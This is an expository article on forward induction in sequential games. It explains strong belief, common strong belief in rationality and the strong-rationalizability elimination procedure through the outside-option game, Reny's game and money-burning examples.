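# Forward-induction reasoning in sequential games: what it predicts about play paths and how the predictions depend on beliefs

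## What forward induction is, and a game that shows it

Forward induction is a form of reasoning in game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each person's result depends on what others choose. A player who uses it assumes that an opponent had a good reason for their earlier moves, and uses that reason to predict what the opponent will do next. For instance, someone who turns down a sure $20 to enter a contest probably isn't planning a move that could earn at most $10 there.

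Forward induction matters most when a player sees an unexpected move and has to interpret it. Man (2009), in *Forward Induction Equilibrium*, describes forward induction as continuing to believe, for as long as the facts allow, that opponents have maximized their expected utility so far.

### Sequential games, strategies and paths

In a sequential game, players move over time, and at least some learn something about earlier moves before they choose. Game theorists draw such a game as a tree that starts at a single point, has a branch for each possible move, and stops at end points, where each player receives a payoff. Payoffs are numbers that represent a player's preferences, and a player who is unsure what will happen compares their probability-weighted averages. A history is the list of moves made so far.

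In a sequential game, two players may have to move simultaneously at the same history. Both know everything that came before, but neither sees the other's choice. The main game in this section includes such simultaneous moves.

A strategy is a rule that gives a player's move at every point where that player might have to act. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 2* of an MIT course, calls it "a complete contingent plan". The path of play is the sequence of moves that the players actually make from the start of the game to an end point. A strategy also covers points off the path, which the predicted play never reaches. The moves it gives there matter because whether a player wants to stay on the path depends on what that player thinks would happen after leaving it.

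Battigalli and Siniscalchi (2001), in *Strong Belief and Forward Induction Reasoning*, call a player rational if, at every history the player's own strategy allows play to reach, the rest of the strategy gives the best expected payoff given what the player believes at that history. A rational player in this sense need not be wise or well informed. The definition puts no condition on moves at histories that the strategy itself rules out. For example, if a player plans to walk away at the start, no move planned for later can make the player irrational, because the strategy keeps play from reaching it.

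In a Nash equilibrium, the best-known prediction in game theory, each player's strategy is a best reply to the others. In sequential games, this condition does not rule out threats that a player would not carry out. Van Damme (2002) shows this in *Strategic Equilibrium* with a game modelled on one that Reinhard Selten published in 1965. Player 1 can end the game at once, which gives player 1 a payoff of 1 and player 2 a payoff of 3, or pass the move to player 2. Player 2 then chooses between an outcome that gives both players 0 and one that gives player 1 a payoff of 3 and player 2 a payoff of 1. It is a Nash equilibrium for player 1 to end the game and for player 2 to plan to choose 0 for both. Given that plan, player 1 does best to end the game, and the plan does not reduce player 2's payoff because player 2 never has to move. But if player 1 did pass, player 2 would abandon the plan, since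 1 is better than 0.

Backward induction removes such threats. It solves a game from its last decisions to its first, ignoring how play reached each decision. In a game like Selten's, player 2 would choose a payoff of 1 over 0, so player 1 foresees this and passes the move to player 2.

When the last decisions are simultaneous, there is no single last mover to start from, so game theorists use subgame-perfect equilibrium instead. A subgame is a part of the tree that begins at one point, includes everything after it, and could be played as a game by itself. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a combination of strategies that are mutual best replies in every subgame, including those the players never reach.

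### The outside-option game

Player 1 moves first and can either choose Out, which ends the game with a payoff of 2 for each player, or enter. If player 1 enters, both players choose at the same time, player 1 between T and B and player 2 between L and R. The table lists player 1's payoff first.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| Out | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Enter, then T | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Enter, then B | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

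After player 1 enters, the two play a "battle of the sexes", a game in which two people want to coordinate but disagree about how. Player 1 prefers (T, L), player 2 prefers (B, R), and both get zero if they fail to coordinate. Man uses these payoffs. Van Damme's version differs only in that Out gives player 2 a payoff of zero. This doesn't affect the argument, because player 2 has no decision to make when player 1 takes Out.

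On its own, the battle of the sexes has three Nash equilibria: (T, L), (B, R), and one in which both players randomize. In the randomized equilibrium, player 1 chooses T with probability 3/4, player 2 chooses L with probability 1/4, and each expects a payoff of 3/4. Working backwards, player 1 compares the value of entering with the 2 from Out. If (T, L) would follow, entry is worth 3 and player 1 enters. If (B, R) or the randomized equilibrium would follow, entry is worth 1 or 3/4, and player 1 stays out. Backward reasoning therefore allows two paths, Out and entry followed by (T, L).

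In one subgame-perfect equilibrium, player 1's strategy is Out and B, and player 2's is R. After entry, R is player 2's best reply to B (3 against 0), and B is player 1's best reply to R (1 against 0). Player 1 stays out because entering would yield only 1. The threat of R therefore deters entry, and it is more credible than the threat in Selten's kind of game because player 2 would want to carry it out if player 2 expected B.

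Forward induction challenges that proviso. Suppose player 2 expected Out, but player 1 enters. Entering and then playing B gives player 1 at most 1, while Out guarantees 2, so no belief about player 2 could justify that plan. Entering and then playing T can give player 1 3, and it is better than Out if player 1 thinks L has a probability above 2/3. So if player 1 is rational, entry signals T. Player 2's best reply to T is L, which gives player 2 1 instead of the 0 from R. Player 1 anticipates this reasoning, expects L and enters. Forward induction therefore predicts entry followed by (T, L), with payoffs of 3 and 1, and rules out the equilibrium with Out.

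This outcome is bad for player 2. If player 1 had believed that player 2 would stick to R, player 1 would have stayed out and player 2 would have earned a payoff of 2. But by the time player 2 has to choose, that payoff is no longer available.

The argument depends on the size of player 1's outside payoff, which is 2 in this game. If it is below 1, a player 1 who is confident enough that player 2 will play R can sensibly enter and play B, so player 2 can no longer infer player 1's next move from entry. Between 1 and 3, only a plan to play T can explain entry. Above 3, even the best result after entry is worse for player 1 than staying out, so player 2 cannot find a rational explanation for entry.

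### What player 2 believes after a surprise

Most steps in this argument are arithmetic, but the crucial one, about what player 2 believes after an unexpected entry, is not. If player 2 began the game certain that player 1 would choose Out, entry had probability zero, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, would require dividing by zero. Player 2 then has to form a new belief, which the old one does not determine.

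Player 2 can treat player 1's entry as a slip, reasoning that player 1 suffered, in van Damme's words, "a sudden stroke of irrationality" at the first move but will now play B as planned. Then R is the best reply, and the equilibrium with Out survives. Player 2 need not be sure that player 1 will play B, because R is better than L as long as the probability of T is below 3/4.

Assuming that players make larger mistakes less often does not solve the problem. Roger Myerson's proper equilibrium, from 1978, makes this assumption, measuring a mistake by how much it lowers the player's payoff. If player 2 plays R, player 1 gets 0 from entering and playing T and 1 from entering and playing B, so B is the smaller mistake and player 2 may expect it. Van Damme and Manea (2016), in *Equilibrium Refinements*, both point out that the equilibrium with Out is proper. It passes this test because the test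 measures each mistake on the assumption that player 2 will play R, and the forward-induction argument disputes that assumption.

Player 2 can instead read the entry as purposeful. Van Damme advises player 2 to check whether the move has a rational interpretation before concluding that player 1 made a mistake. One such interpretation is that player 1 expects to get more than 2 and trusts player 2 to see this. According to Wolitzky, backward induction makes sense if unexpected moves are "trembles", meaning accidental departures from a plan, while forward induction makes sense if they are deliberate attempts to influence opponents' play.

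Under the purposeful reading, player 1's two choices are parts of one plan. Van Damme shows why this matters by splitting player 1 into two agents with the same payoffs, one who decides whether to enter and one who picks T or B. One agent's entry is then no evidence of what the other intends, so Out becomes a sensible result. Man concludes that when player 1 is a single agent, the part of the game after entry "cannot be treated as a game on its own". (B, R) is a fully sound equilibrium of that part considered alone, but it fails because of how the players got there, which backward induction ignores.

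A fair objection to this argument is that in an equilibrium, as Manea notes, everyone expects the specified strategies and nothing else. If player 1 expected R, entering would lose whether T or B came next. So to see the entry as rational, player 2 must conclude that player 1 did not expect R, which means the players did not both expect the equilibrium. Man's answer is to suppose that a player who departs from the predicted path knows the path but may be unsure what would happen off it. That seems reasonable, since nobody has watched play off the path, but it is an extra assumption. Rationality alone does not determine how player 2 should revise a belief that has just turned out false, and player 2 can attribute the entry to a mistake without making a logical error.

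### Where the idea came from

Battigalli and Siniscalchi credit the earliest example they know of to the game theorist Elon Kohlberg. Van Damme says he adapted his version of the outside-option game from one that Kohlberg discussed in a 1981 conference paper on problems with perfect equilibrium (Selten's refinement of Nash equilibrium, based on small "trembles", or mistakes, in play). The example showed that an equilibrium could pass the existing tests and still look unconvincing once a player considered why the opponent had moved.

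Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, asked what the players' rationality and information imply about the result of a game, without assuming an equilibrium. His answer, rationalizability, keeps the strategies that are best replies to some belief about opponents' strategies, where those strategies must be justifiable in the same way. The strategies that remain need not form a Nash equilibrium. In sequential games, though, what players learn during play often rules out some Nash equilibria that seem unreasonable. Man thinks Pearce's paper is probably the earliest work to identify reasonable beliefs in a sequential game round by round.

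In *On the Strategic Stability of Equilibria*, Kohlberg and Mertens (1986) asked which equilibria are self-enforcing. Two of the conditions they thought necessary bear directly on the outside-option game. Iterated dominance means, roughly, that a solution should survive the removal of strategies that no sensible player would use. Once "enter, then B" is removed from the table, R can never do better than L, so player 2 has no reason to threaten R. Invariance means that the solution should not depend on how the tree is drawn. The table alone is enough for the forward-induction argument, since player 2's choice affects the payoffs only in the two rows where player 1 enters. Kohlberg and Mertens also used the name "forward induction" for a property of the sets of equilibria that met their standard of stability.

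A decade later, *Strategic Rationality Orderings* (1996) named the common idea the "rationalization principle", which says that a player should always try to interpret opponents' past actions as rational. This principle can be formalized in many ways, and the textbook chapter *Forward Induction* acknowledges that the literature has no unique definition. Battigalli and Siniscalchi don't call any version the right one, but sort several by how much a player assumes about an opponent's reasoning. In the simplest, the player assumes only that the opponent is rational. That assumption is enough for player 2 to choose L in the outside-option game, and player 1 needs only to anticipate that choice.

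## Strong belief: holding a hypothesis until play contradicts it

Player 2 chooses L in the outside-option game only if player 2 still thinks player 1 is rational after a surprise entry. To state that condition exactly, game theorists need to describe what a player believes at every point of the game, including points the player expects never to reach. They also need to describe beliefs about beliefs, because player 1's decision to enter depends on how player 1 thinks player 2 will interpret it.

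### Beliefs at every point of the game

A conditional belief system gives a player one probability distribution over the opponents' strategies for each history. Battigalli and Siniscalchi use a version that goes back to the mathematician Alfréd Rényi and has three conditions. First, the player is certain of what play has already revealed, so at each history the strategies that could have led there have a total probability of 1. Second, the beliefs at each history obey the ordinary laws of probability. The third condition, the chain rule, links beliefs at different histories. If A is part of B, and B is part of C, then

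μ(A given C) = μ(A given B) × μ(B given C),

where μ stands for the player's probabilities.

In the outside-option game, let C be the set of all player 1's strategies, B the set of those that enter, and A the set of those that enter and then play T. Suppose player 2 starts with a probability of 90% for Out, 8% for entering and playing T, and 2% for entering and playing the action B. The chain rule gives 0.08 = μ(A given B) × 0.10, so after entry player 2 gives T a probability of 80%. That is above 3/4, so L is the best reply. But if player 2 starts certain of Out, the rule gives 0 = μ(A given B) × 0, which holds whatever probability player 2 gives T after entry.

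Player 1 learns nothing about player 2 by entering, because player 2 hasn't moved yet. Player 1 therefore gives L the same probability before and after entering.

Theorists have used looser and stricter versions of these conditions. *Belief change, Rationality, and Strategic Reasoning in Sequential Games* (Battigalli, Catonini and Manili, 2021) compares three versions using an example. Isa goes left or right while Joe, at the same moment, quits or continues, and Isa is certain that Joe will quit. If Joe continues, Isa learns the same thing about Joe whichever way Isa went, so Rényi's conditions require Isa's new belief about Joe to be the same in both cases. The looser version only requires players to update by Bayes' rule whenever they can, so Isa's new belief may depend on which way Isa went. The stricter version requires players to revise their beliefs as if they could learn any fact about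 the opponents' strategies, even one that play could never reveal.

Battigalli and colleagues prove that the choice does not affect what forward induction predicts. Whether a strategy is optimal depends only on beliefs at histories that the strategy allows. If Isa goes right, it doesn't matter what Isa would have believed after going left.

### Types: beliefs about beliefs

Player 1 has a belief about what player 2 will do, a belief about what player 2 believes, and so on without end. In 1967, John Harsanyi found a compact way to describe such a hierarchy. A type structure lists possible types for each player and gives each type a conditional belief system about the opponent's strategy and type. Since the opponent's type also has beliefs, a reader can recover the hierarchy to any depth. Dekel and Siniscalchi (2015), in *Epistemic Game Theory*, stress that types are a modelling device and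 that only the hierarchies they represent are real.

The beliefs have to cover strategies and types together. Dekel and Siniscalchi explain why with a game in which two players want to make the same choice, H or T. Player 1 thinks player 2 is equally likely to choose either, and equally likely to expect H or T from player 1. These probabilities don't determine whether player 1 thinks player 2 is rational. Player 1 may think that player 2 will choose whatever player 2 expects from player 1, which is rational, or that player 2 will always choose the opposite, which isn't.

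Battigalli and Siniscalchi give a small type structure for the outside-option game. For simplicity, the table below leaves out one type of player 2. It also adds descriptive names for the types.

| Type | Certain at the start that | Certain after entry that |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1, wary | player 2 is doubting and will play R | player 2 is doubting and will play R |
| Player 1, confident | player 2 is trusting and will play L | player 2 is trusting and will play L |
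| Player 2, doubting | player 1 is wary and will take Out | player 1 is wary and will play B |
| Player 2, trusting | player 1 is confident and will enter and play T | player 1 is confident and will play T |

A state consists of a strategy and a type for each player. A player is rational at a state if their strategy is a best reply to their type's beliefs at every history the strategy allows. Entering and playing T is rational for a confident player 1, who expects 3 from it, but irrational for a wary one, who expects 0 and could get 2 by staying out. Entering and playing B is irrational for every type, but the structure includes states in which player 1 does this so that a doubting player 2 can believe it after entry.

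Four types leave out almost every belief the players might have. For instance, neither type of player 1 is 60% sure of L. A type structure is complete if it contains a type for every conditional belief system about an opponent's strategies and types. A complete structure needs infinitely many types, but Battigalli and Siniscalchi showed in earlier work how to construct one for any finite game.

This definition of completeness does not mention hierarchies, but *Complete Conditional Type Structures (Extended Abstract)* (2023) proves that a complete structure contains all of them if the sets of types are compact and beliefs vary continuously from type to type. Under a weaker technical condition, it proves only that the structure contains every belief up to any finite depth.

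Completeness matters because anything a structure leaves out becomes an assumption about the players. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* points out that every finite model contains such assumptions. The players in a finite model all take for granted that certain logically possible beliefs do not occur.

### Belief that holds only at the start

Perhaps the most natural way to model rationality in the game is to assume that, before the first move, each player is certain that the other is rational, certain that the other is certain of this, and so on. Dekel and Siniscalchi call this initial common belief in rationality and credit it to Elchanan Ben-Porath (1997).

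Player 1 can still choose Out under this assumption. This happens in the state where player 1 is wary and chooses Out, and player 2 is doubting and plans R. These are the plans from the equilibrium with Out, and each is a best reply to what that player expects, so both players are rational. Each player also starts out certain of the other's actual type and plan, and therefore certain that the other is rational. The same holds at every further level of belief.

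The problem arises only if player 1 enters. A doubting player 2 then concludes that player 1 is wary and about to play B, even though no rational player enters and plays B. Initial common belief in rationality does not restrict beliefs after a surprise, so player 2 can stop believing that player 1 is rational just when that belief would matter.

Theorists still use both assumptions. Wang (2026), for example, studies a solution based on common initial belief in rationality and treats the version with forward induction as a refinement of it.

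### Strong belief

A player strongly believes a hypothesis if the player would be certain of it at the start and at every later history that could occur if it were true. Battigalli and Siniscalchi compare it to a "working hypothesis", which the player gives up only when the evidence makes it impossible. At histories that contradict the hypothesis, the player may believe anything that fits what has happened.

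The philosopher Robert Stalnaker independently reached the same idea and called it "absolutely robust belief". *Belief revision in games* (Stalnaker 1998) starts from the observation that whether a choice is rational depends on both the player's current beliefs and how the player would revise them after a surprise. In Stalnaker's framework, players have beliefs conditional on every event, including facts about other people's thoughts that no move could reveal. Battigalli and Siniscalchi condition only on histories, which players can observe. This restriction lets them build complete type structures, whereas they knew of no proof that such structures exist in Stalnaker's framework. Stalnaker's results therefore need the extra condition that the model is rich enough for the game.

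Now suppose that player 2 strongly believes that player 1 is rational. A confident player 1 can rationally enter and play T, so entry does not contradict this hypothesis, and player 2 must remain certain of it after seeing entry. Entering is rational only if player 1 then plays T, which excludes the doubting type and leaves the trusting type, whose best reply is L.

This determines what player 2 does, but player 1 might still wrongly expect R and take Out. If player 1 is also certain at the start that player 2 is rational and that player 2 strongly believes player 1 is rational, then player 1 expects L, enters and plays T.

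Player 2 needs strong belief because player 2 has to interpret player 1's move. Initial belief is enough for player 1, who learns nothing about player 2 before choosing between T and B. But player 1's belief must cover how player 2 would react to a surprise, as well as player 2's rationality, because a player 2 who reacts with doubt is still rational and plays R.

The argument also requires the structure to include the confident type. Without that type, no rational player 1 would ever enter, so entry would show that player 1 is not rational. Player 2 could then expect B without violating strong belief. A small structure that omits the confident type can therefore make Out a possible outcome again, so it can be used to model a shared convention about beliefs.

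### Two ways in which strong belief is unusual

Ordinary certainty satisfies two rules. Someone who is certain of a claim is certain of anything that follows from it, and being certain of two claims separately is equivalent to being certain that both are true. Strong belief violates the first rule and one direction of the second.

For example, a host may be sure that a guest is punctual and that the trains are running normally. If the guest then arrives late, the host has to give up one of these beliefs. The delay doesn't refute either belief by itself, because a train problem could have delayed a punctual guest, or the guest could be unpunctual and the trains running normally.

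In the outside-option game, the two claims are "player 1 is rational" and "player 1 expects R". If both are true, player 1 takes Out, so they can't both be true if player 1 enters. But either claim alone is consistent with entry, since player 1 might be rational and expect L, or might expect R and enter irrationally.

Suppose a doubting player 2 starts out certain that player 1 is rational and that player 1 expects R. Entry contradicts the combination of these two claims, so strong belief in the combination places no condition on what player 2 thinks after entry. Player 2 therefore strongly believes the combination. But player 2 does not strongly believe that player 1 is rational, because entry is consistent with that claim and player 2 drops it anyway. So a player can strongly believe a specific claim without strongly believing a more general claim that follows from it. The general claim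 is compatible with more histories, and the player has to hold on to it at all of them.

Strong belief is not monotonic. Battigalli and Friedenberg (2012), in *Forward induction reasoning revisited*, use this property to explain why adding types to a structure can eliminate an outcome under forward induction, even though it allows the players more possible beliefs. For example, Out disappears once the confident type is available.

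The rule about two claims still holds in one direction. If a player strongly believes each of two claims, the player strongly believes that both are true. This is because any history compatible with both claims being true together is compatible with each claim, so the player is certain of each there, and hence of both.

The reverse does not hold, as the doubting player 2 shows. No type of player 2 could strongly believe each of the two claims separately. After entry, such a type would have to be certain that player 1 is rational and expects R. A rational player 1 who expects R takes Out, but player 2 has just seen player 1 enter.

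### Common strong belief in rationality

For ordinary belief, common belief in rationality means that everyone believes everyone is rational, everyone believes that everyone believes it, and so on. Battigalli and Siniscalchi show that replacing ordinary belief with strong belief in this definition can fail, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that it works. Their example is a game by Philip Reny in which two players take turns choosing whether to stop the game or continue, and player 1 moves first.

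| How the game ends | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 stops at the first move | 3 | 0 |
| Player 2 stops at the second move | 1 | 2 |
| Player 1 stops at the third move | 2 | 1 |
| Player 2 stops at the fourth move | 0 | 3 |
| Nobody stops | 4 | 0 |

A rational player 2 stops at the fourth move, since 3 is better than 0. Player 1 can get 3 by stopping immediately and can do better only if nobody ever stops. So a rational player 1 continues at the first move only if player 1 thinks player 2 is likely to make an irrational choice later.

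If player 1 is rational and strongly believes that player 2 is rational, player 1 stops immediately. Continuing therefore contradicts these two claims together, but again it contradicts neither claim alone. A rational player 1 might continue in the hope that player 2 will blunder, and a player 1 who strongly believes that player 2 is rational might continue irrationally.

The simple recipe requires player 2 to strongly believe each claim separately. If player 1 continued, player 2 would have to be certain of both claims, which is impossible. No state meets this requirement, even in a complete type structure, so the recipe wrongly rules out every way of playing the game, including the sensible one in which player 1 stops at once.

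The solution is to have players strongly believe combinations of claims that grow step by step. Battigalli and Friedenberg set out the conditions for two players in this way:

- R¹: the player is rational.
- R²: the player satisfies R¹ and strongly believes that the opponent satisfies R¹.
- R³: the player satisfies R² and strongly believes that the opponent satisfies R².

Each further condition on the list adds strong belief that the opponent satisfies the one before. Rationality and common strong belief in rationality holds at a state if both players satisfy every condition.

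Each condition includes all the earlier ones, so they cannot require conflicting beliefs. Under R³, as Dekel and Siniscalchi explain, a player is certain of R² at any history where the opponent's moves so far are compatible with it. If the moves are compatible only with R¹, the player is certain of R¹. If they are compatible with neither, the player may believe anything that fits the moves. In Reny's game, player 2 starts out certain that player 1 is rational and that player 1 strongly believes in player 2's rationality. If player 1 continues, player 2 gives up the second belief and keeps the first.

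Battigalli and Siniscalchi describe the conditions as increasing degrees of "strategic sophistication". Players believe an opponent has the highest degree consistent with the opponent's moves so far. In the outside-option game, the first three conditions imply entry followed by (T, L).

Ranking beliefs this way means assuming that when people change their minds, they give up belief in an opponent's rationality last, after any view about what the opponent expects. The doubting player 2 does the opposite, still believing that player 1 expects R and concluding that player 1 is irrational. Battigalli and Siniscalchi acknowledge that the assumptions behind their ranking are "rather strong".

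Even the step-by-step version can be impossible to satisfy if the type structure doesn't suit the game. Battigalli and Friedenberg describe a structure for a game like the outside-option game in which every type of the player without the option starts out certain that the other will enter and then make the dominated choice, B in the version here. None of these types believes at the start that the other player is rational, so none satisfies R². But in the complete structures that Battigalli and Siniscalchi construct for finite games, at least one state always satisfies the whole list.

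## The elimination procedure that produces the prediction

Checking R¹, R², R³ and the later conditions directly would mean searching an infinite type structure. In a finite game, strong rationalizability is an easier procedure for finding the strategies that satisfy all of them. It starts with every strategy in the game and removes some in each round. It uses beliefs about opponents' strategies but not beliefs about their beliefs, so a reader can solve a small game with it by hand.

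Pearce proposed the first version of the procedure in 1984, and many papers call it extensive-form rationalizability. Battigalli and colleagues avoid that name because theorists have extended rationalizability to sequential games in several ways.

### How the procedure works

Let S₁ⁿ and S₂ⁿ be the strategies that players 1 and 2 have left after round n. Before the first round, both players have all their strategies. In round n, player 1 keeps a strategy if it survived round n − 1 and if there is a conditional belief system μ with two properties:

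- The strategy is a best reply to μ at every history the strategy allows.
- μ(S₂ⁿ⁻¹ given h) = 1 at every history h that some strategy in S₂ⁿ⁻¹ could lead to.

The second property is strong belief in player 2's remaining strategies. At histories that none of those strategies can reach, μ can be any belief that fits the moves so far. The procedure applies the same test to player 2's strategies, with the roles reversed, and removes both players' failing strategies at the same time. It stops when a round removes nothing, since the next round would repeat the same test on the same strategies. Battigalli and Siniscalchi show that each player always has at least one strategy left.

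The outside-option game takes three rounds.

| After round | Player 1 has left | Player 2 has left | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Out; enter and T; enter and B | L; R | |
| 1 | Out; enter and T | L; R | Entering and playing B pays at most 1, while Out pays 2 |
| 2 | Out; enter and T | L | After entry, player 2 has to be certain of T |
| 3 | Enter and T | L | Player 1 is certain of L, so entering pays 3 |

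Only round 2 depends on what player 2 believes after a surprise. If player 2 had to believe in the remaining strategies only at the start of the game, R and Out would both survive.

### Giving the opponent as much credit as possible

As the procedure removes strategies, fewer histories are compatible with those that remain. A player can then face a history that contradicts the latest set of survivors but not an earlier, larger set. Battigalli and colleagues explain why a player must strongly believe the earlier sets too. If a player only had to strongly believe the latest set, the player could expect the opponent to act irrationally at such a history, even though a rational strategy could also have led there.

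The procedure avoids this because a strategy must pass the test in every round. Equivalently, for each earlier round, players strongly believe that their opponents use strategies that survived it. This is the best-rationalization principle, which Battigalli formulated in 1996 and which says that a player should credit an opponent with the highest degree of strategic sophistication consistent with the opponent's moves so far.

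The number of rounds that a strategy survives measures its sophistication. At each history, a player finds the latest round after which the opponent still has a strategy that could lead to it. The player is then certain that the opponent is using one of the strategies left after that round.

### Burning money

*Signaling Future Actions and the Potential for Sacrifice* (Ben-Porath and Dekel, 1992) applies forward induction to games in which a player can first destroy some of their own payoff. The version here uses the payoffs of the outside-option game, but instead of an outside option, player 1 can publicly burn 1 unit of payoff before the two players choose simultaneously.

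| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| Keep, then T | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Keep, then B | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |
| Burn, then T | 2, 1 | −1, 0 |
| Burn, then B | −1, 0 | 0, 3 |

Player 2 sees whether player 1 burned the unit, so player 2's strategy specifies one reply if player 1 keeps it and another if player 1 burns it. The procedure takes five rounds:

1. Player 1 drops the plan to burn and play B, which pays at most 0. Keeping the unit is always better. If player 1 thinks L has probability p after keeping it, T is worth 3p and B is worth 1 − p, and the larger of these is at least 3/4.
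2. Burning and playing T can still be rational, so after seeing player 1 burn the unit, player 2 has to expect T. Player 2 drops every strategy that replies to burning with R.
3. Player 1 is now certain of getting 2 by burning and playing T. Keeping the unit and playing B pays at most 1, so player 1 drops that plan.
4. If player 1 keeps the unit, player 2 now has to expect T there too, and drops R as a reply.
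5. Player 1 expects L in either case. Keeping the unit and playing T pays 3, while burning it and playing T pays 2, so player 1 drops burning.

Player 1 burns nothing and gets their preferred outcome, with payoffs of 3 and 1. Having the option to burn is enough to produce this result. Without that option, the procedure could not eliminate any strategy from the simultaneous game, because each one is a best reply to something the other player might do.

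The best-rationalization principle matters here because the last round removes burning. If player 1 burned the unit anyway, player 2 could not believe that player 1's strategy had survived all five rounds. But burning and playing T survived four rounds, so player 2 would still expect T and reply with L. If player 2 could instead treat burning as a sign of irrationality, R would be a possible reply, burning would no longer guarantee player 1 a payoff of 2, and the argument would fail at the third step.

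Ben-Porath and Dekel's own example has payoffs of 5 and 1, and player 1 can burn 2 units. They also prove a general result for finite two-player games in which player 1 prefers one outcome to all others and player 2's strategy in that outcome is the only best reply to player 1's. If player 1 can burn any number of sufficiently small units, player 1 gets this outcome without burning any. They prove this by repeatedly removing weakly dominated strategies, a method described at the end of this section. Shimoji's *On forward induction in money-burning games* (2002) shows that strong rationalizability gives the same unique outcome in these games.

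Sometimes player 1 needs a choice of amounts to burn. In another of Ben-Porath and Dekel's examples, (T, L) pays both players 90, (B, R) pays both 72, and any other combination pays both 0. Without burning, player 1 can always expect at least 40. Burning therefore signals T only if the amount is at least 32, since burning less would leave player 1 more than 40 from (B, R). But burning 32 and playing T pays only 58, which doesn't rule out keeping the money and playing B for 72.

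Two amounts, such as 33 and 16, are enough. Burning 33 signals T, so it guarantees player 1 a payoff of 57. Burning 16 and playing B yields at most 56, so burning 16 now also signals T and guarantees 74. Keeping the money and playing B yields at most 72, which is less than 74, so keeping the money also signals T.

### Objections to the money-burning result

Ben-Porath and Dekel point out that their result depends on who can burn money and when. Usually both players can make a sacrifice, and if they do so in turn before the simultaneous game, the one who goes last gets their preferred outcome. Signals sent by giving up an outside option have the same problem.

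For instance, suppose player 2 in the outside-option game can burn 1 unit after player 1 enters but before they make their simultaneous choices. Burning and playing L would give player 2 at most 0, so player 1 infers from burning that player 2 will play R. Player 1's best reply is B, which leaves player 2 with 3 − 1 = 2. This is more than player 2 would get from (T, L), so player 1 can no longer expect that outcome after entering. Player 1 therefore expects at most 1 from entering and takes Out.

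Burning can also fail when the players want the same outcome. In one of Ben-Porath and Dekel's examples, cooperation pays both players 9, and each can burn 1.5, with both moving simultaneously. Both may burn and then fail to cooperate, because each expected cooperation only if they were the only one to burn. Ben-Porath and Dekel conclude that signalling future actions is "at the least, problematic".

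It is less clear that competing signals make forward induction inconsistent. Bicchieri and Schulte (1996), in *Common Reasoning About Admissibility*, discuss an example by Kohlberg. Player 2 moves first and can stop, which yields payoffs of (0, 2), with player 1's payoff listed first. If player 2 continues, player 1 can stop, which yields (2, 0). If player 1 also continues, they play a battle of the sexes in which (T, L) yields (4, 1) and (B, R) yields (1, 4). Each player gives up a payoff of 2 by continuing, so player 2 seems to signal R and player 1 seems to signal T, but (T, R) yields (0, 0).

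Elimination resolves the conflict in two rounds. The first removes player 1's plan to continue and play B and player 2's plan to continue and play L, since each yields at most 1. If player 2 continues, player 1 now has to expect R. Continuing and playing T would yield 0, so player 1 stops. Player 2 also expects 0 from continuing, because player 1 will either stop or play T against R. So player 2 stops at the first move. Bicchieri and Schulte conclude that neither signal was credible.

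Another reason for doubt is the amount of reasoning that money burning requires. In the fourth round, player 2 has seen player 1 do nothing unusual, but still has to work out what player 1 expected player 2 to infer from a sacrifice that player 1 didn't make. Battigalli and Siniscalchi note that a simpler procedure of Stalnaker's, based only on the assumption that players believe their opponents are rational whenever possible, doesn't select this outcome. In the version with 1 unit, Stalnaker's procedure removes player 1's plan to keep the unit and play B, but still allows player 2 to play R after player 1 keeps the unit. Player 1 may therefore burn the unit to be safe.

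### Why the procedure matches common strong belief in rationality

Battigalli and Siniscalchi prove that, in any complete type structure, a strategy survives n rounds exactly when some type of the player could use it and satisfy condition Rⁿ. It survives every round exactly when it is consistent with rationality and common strong belief in rationality. Their proof is by induction on the number of rounds.

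Suppose the result holds for round n, and take a player who satisfies Rⁿ⁺¹. This player is rational and strongly believes that the opponent satisfies each condition up to Rⁿ. An opponent who satisfies Rⁿ can use exactly the strategies that survived n rounds. A history is therefore compatible with Rⁿ exactly when one of those strategies could lead to it, and at every such history the player is certain that the opponent is using one of them. The same holds for the earlier conditions and rounds, so the player's strategy passes the test in round n + 1.

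The other direction requires showing that, for any strategy that survives round n + 1, some type could use it and satisfy Rⁿ⁺¹. Some belief system μ justifies the strategy, but μ covers only the opponent's strategies. Battigalli and Siniscalchi pair each of those strategies with a type, chosen to make the opponent as sophisticated as that strategy permits. This turns μ into beliefs about both strategies and types. Because the structure is complete, it has a type with exactly these beliefs, and this type satisfies Rⁿ⁺¹ when it uses the original strategy.

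For example, L survives round 2 of the outside-option game because player 2 can be certain, after entry, that player 1 will play T. The proof pairs the strategy of entering and playing T with a type for which it is rational, such as the confident type from the previous section. It also requires a type of player 2 who is certain of that pair after entry, such as the trusting type. A structure that leaves out the confident type may have no type for which entering and playing T is rational.

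The procedure ends after finitely many rounds, but the list of conditions is infinite. Because the sets of types are compact, at least one state satisfies the whole list if, for every n, some state satisfies the first n conditions.

Battigalli and Siniscalchi's theorem shows what someone who uses strong rationalizability assumes about players' beliefs. Whether those assumptions are plausible depends on the situation, so they warn against reading the theorem as an unqualified argument for the procedure.

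### Changes that leave the predicted path alone

The procedure removes every strategy that fails the test as soon as it fails. It isn't obvious that removing one strategy at a time, or removing player 2's strategies first, would give the same answer, because strong belief is not monotonic. Keeping a strategy for longer can change how an opponent explains a surprising move.

In *On non-monotonic strategic reasoning*, Catonini (2018) proves that the order of elimination does not affect the predicted paths in finite games where players observe all past moves. The elimination may be slow, but it must never remove a strategy that is a best reply to beliefs still allowed, and it must eventually remove all others. Catonini credits earlier proofs to Andrés Perea and to Chen and Micali (2013), who used a form of dominance instead of working directly with strong belief.

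The order can, however, affect strategies off the path. In Reny's game from the previous section, the first round of the usual order removes player 1's plan to continue once and then stop, which yields at most 2, while stopping immediately yields 3. It also removes player 2's plan to continue twice. So if player 1 continues at the first move, player 2 has to expect player 1 to continue again, and therefore also continues, planning to stop at the fourth move for a payoff of 3. Player 1 knows that player 2 will not continue twice, and stops immediately.

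Now suppose the first round removes only player 2's plan to continue twice. In the second round, player 1 drops both plans that begin by continuing. Because both are dropped in the same round, neither is a better explanation if player 1 unexpectedly continues. Player 2 may then expect player 1 to stop at the third move, and may therefore stop at the second. Player 2's possible plans have changed, but player 1 still stops at the first move.

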